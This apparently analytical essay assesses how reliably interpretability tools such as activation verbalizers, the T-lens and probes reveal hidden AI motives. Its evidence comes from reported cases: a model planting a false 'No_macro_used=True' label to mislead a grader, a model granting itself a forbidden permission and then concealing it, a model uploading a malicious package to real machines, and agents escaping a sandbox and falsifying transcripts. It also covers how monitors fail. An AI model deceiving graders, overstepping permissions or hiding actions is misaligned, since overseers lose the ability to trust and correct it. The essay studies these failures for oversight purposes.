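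The graph didn't test the more alarming claim about deception. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive, because the explanations at earlier tokens didn't mention deception. That inference holds only if the NLA usually reports a plan at tokens where the model has one. In the blackmail test, the NLA didn't report suspicion that reliably, even right next to places where the model had written that it suspected a test. A behavioural check might be more informative. If the model misreported the result just as often when it knew the user could see the tool's output, concealment would be an unlikely motive.

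### Unspoken reasoning about a grader

During training, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, shortcuts that expand into longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and put the line `No_macro_used=True` at the top of its script. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA's explanations described reasoning about a grader and described the line as a trick to mislead it, although the model had written nothing of the kind.

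Anyone can check that the script used a macro and that the label was false. The claim about the model's purpose is uncheckable, but it is easy to guess, because a false label has little use except to mislead whoever inspects the script. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers made Opus 4.6 choose odd numbers more often by editing "reward" to "penalty". This supports the idea that a model can respond to a reward without mentioning it, but it is not evidence about why Mythos Preview added the label, because the experiment used a different model and a prompt that openly stated the reward. A closer test would repeat the original task with a note that nobody will grade the result, and count how often the label still appears.

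Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes another case, in which Mythos Preview inserted code into a file to give itself a permission it shouldn't have had, then removed the code and described this as innocent tidying. The auditors had two kinds of internal evidence: representations of "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" became active, and the verbalizer described the action as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

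The two methods agree, but both may be responding to the same text. The transcript already shows an unauthorised change and then its removal, and a representation of concealment might activate on that sequence much as it would on a crime story. The agreement would be better evidence of a motive if both signals stayed low when the model tidied up after an authorised change.

The case from Claude Opus 4.8's training is harder to explain by the text alone, because neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned a grader. It also matters for deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 includes an assessment of high-stakes misalignment, and a model that behaves well only when it expects a grade could do better in such an assessment than in use. But training tasks tend to look like work that someone will grade, so a verbalizer might mention a grader for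 any of them. To rule this out, auditors would need to know how often the explanations mention a grader when real users ask for similar work.

### Did Mythos 5 believe it was in a simulation?

The most detailed published use of an NLA in an investigation was on incidents where Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises that required them to retrieve a secret from a fictional company. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic was most worried about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation.

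In July 2026, Anthropic said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. Its investigators then looked for signs of different beliefs in the activations, using an NLA and a simpler tool, the template lens (T-lens). The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word.

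| What the investigators examined | What they found | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| NLA explanations of 234 actions for which the model called its environment simulated | 44 (19%) suggested that it was real, though the nearby text did not | The tool outputs looked real |
| T-lens scores for words like "probably" in sentences that called the environment simulated | Raised at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control | The model was unsure about something else |
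| NLA explanations of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated | 103 (4%) showed stable signs of rationalization | The answers really were arguments for continuing |

Anthropic itself gives the alternative explanation in the last row. The signs counted as stable only if they appeared at ten or more tokens in at least three of five NLA runs. This requirement excludes one-off inventions, but a correct description of the text would also meet it.

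The first row has a similar problem. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each tool output on its own, they judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. An NLA could therefore describe the environment as real because the activation encoded that a web page looked realistic. One explanation described a "real Stripe Checkout page", which could just mean that the payment page worked. Anthropic has published the full transcript, so other researchers could check how often imitation explanations, written without the activations, make the same claim.

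The investigators also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. When they strengthened the signs of a real internet just before the model committed to the upload, it noted that the target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from 11%. It still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time. When they added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

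If the model had known all along that its targets were real, telling it so should have made little difference. The results fit better with the model having doubts it didn't pursue. They partly support the NLA's hints of doubt, but not the stronger reading that the model was lying. Anthropic concludes only that its interpretability results "weakly suggest" a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state.

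The results for a second model, an internal research model, were partly negative. The NLA showed consistent signs of rationalization at one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real. Otherwise, the tools found no evidence in its written reasoning that it was hiding doubts or secretly believed its environment was real. This shows that the tools do not report hidden doubts for every transcript of this kind.

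Anthropic says researchers have the most experience interpreting a model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, so it still trusts these more than the tools. That experience is a reasonable basis for caution with new tools, but it is not a measured error rate, and the models' written reasoning misled Anthropic in July.

### Where the auditors' rules come from

Auditors read explanations for themes, give more weight to claims that recur, treat the output as a source of hypotheses, and try to confirm a hypothesis by another method before relying on it.

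| Rule | Evidence from claims about the text | Evidence from claims about the model's inside |
|---|---|---|
| Read for themes | Themes are true more often than details | No direct test |
| Give weight to repetition | True claims recur across neighbouring tokens more often than false ones | Repeated answers from activation oracles help with secret words, but no similar test covers motives |
| Treat the output as a hypothesis | Not needed | An NLA helped agents find a planted goal |
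| Confirm by another method | Not needed | Depends on whether the second method tests the same claim |

Auditors have applied the first two rules, which came from checkable claims, to uncheckable ones. In the arithmetic case, the researchers set aside a claim about deception because it wasn't repeated, but the evidence for doing so came from claims about texts such as Korean court history.

The other two rules don't require the tool to be accurate most of the time. A tool that produces one good lead in ten may still be worth using if leads are easy to check. The best evidence for using an NLA this way comes from the model with the hidden goal. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA but no training data found the goal in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents without one.

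Of the four rules, only confirmation can establish a particular claim, and auditors can easily confirm less than they think. The faulty training data confirmed a cause of the Russian replies, but not that the model held a belief about the user. The attribution graph confirmed that the model relied on its own arithmetic, but not that it had no intention to deceive.

### From audits to monitoring

Developers now also use these tools to monitor models continuously. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely towards safety work that should be useful within about 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

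The team wants such monitors mainly because reading what models write may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The compute NLAs need is an obstacle to using them instead. In May 2026, Anthropic considered them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training because an NLA generates hundreds of tokens for every activation.

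Monitoring also requires a much lower rate of false alarms than an audit, so a tool with a good record in audits could produce mostly false alarms as a monitor. For example, a tool might detect 80% of cases of hidden reasoning about a grader and wrongly flag 4% of other transcripts. If an auditor has already found suspicious behaviour and puts the probability of hidden reasoning at 50%, a flag raises it to 95%. If the same tool monitors ordinary transcripts, and only one in 1,000 contains such reasoning, about 2% of its flags are correct.

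Outside Anthropic, published investigations have relied less on explanation tools. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that METR's 91-page report never uses the words "activation" or "interpretability". The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An explanation tool might have provided evidence that the agents hadn't edited, but the investigators couldn't query the main model involved, so they would have had to judge the tool's uncheckable claims without running experiments on that model.

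Other organisations are working on tools whose answers are easier to test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes the team's move away from reverse-engineering whole networks towards practical problems on which it can measure progress. The AI company Goodfire trains probes to detect reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour, though the signal alone doesn't show that the model knows it is cheating. A probe scores one category that its developers chose in advance, so they can measure its errors on labelled examples. Unlike an NLA, it can't suggest an unexpected motive.

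Transluce, a non-profit research lab, wants to keep the open-ended questions but make the answers testable. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes training a model on many experiments on another model, then on oversight tasks with verified answers. When someone asks whether the other model has an objective it wouldn't disclose, the trained model should turn the question into a criterion that an experiment can test and produce the data. This is still a plan. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

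### Turning cases into an error rate

Published cases can show that a tool sometimes leads auditors to something real, but not how often. Suppose one team follows up five leads from an NLA and confirms four, while another follows up 80 and confirms four. The first team confirmed 80% of its leads and the second only 5%, but if both publish only their successes, readers see four confirmed leads from each. The hidden-goal experiment is more informative about the success rate because the researchers counted every failed attempt.

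Auditors also choose which parts of long transcripts to read, because running an NLA on every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Auditors often choose parts around behaviour that already seems suspicious, and sometimes they have an explanation in mind before they start. In one audit, Opus 4.6 kept answering 48 to a problem although its own working gave 24. Before running the NLA, the researchers suspected that the model had memorised a wrong answer from its training data. A tool that supports an existing suspicion may have contributed little, and the CHIVE researchers found that other models could often guess the NLA's published explanations from the behaviour alone.

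To estimate an error rate, a laboratory would have to keep records that include its failures:

1. Write down each uncheckable claim before looking for other evidence, along with the tool's version, the target model and the tokens it read.
2. Choose which claims to follow up at random, at least for part of the sample, so that the most striking ones don't decide the result.
3. State in advance what a second method should find if the claim is true and what it should find if the claim is false.
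4. Record whether the claim was confirmed, refuted or left unresolved.
5. Have a model without the activation guess the same facts from the transcript, and record how often it succeeds.

For example, a laboratory might use a second method to check 50 randomly chosen claims, and confirm 15, refute 20 and fail to settle 15. If the second method is reliable, the tool's accuracy on those 50 claims is between 30% (if all the unsettled claims are false) and 60% (if they are all true), a range calculated in the same way as Manski's bounds. Auditors will probably find some kinds of claim much harder to settle than others, so the laboratory should report results separately for claims about causes, beliefs and intentions.

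The second method also makes mistakes, which the laboratory can measure by applying the method to models with planted facts. For now, Anthropic says it is more confident in its automated graders' comparisons between conditions than in their absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both sides of a comparison. An error rate for uncheckable claims would be an absolute rate, so people would need to check a random sample of the graders' decisions, including explanations in which the graders found nothing.
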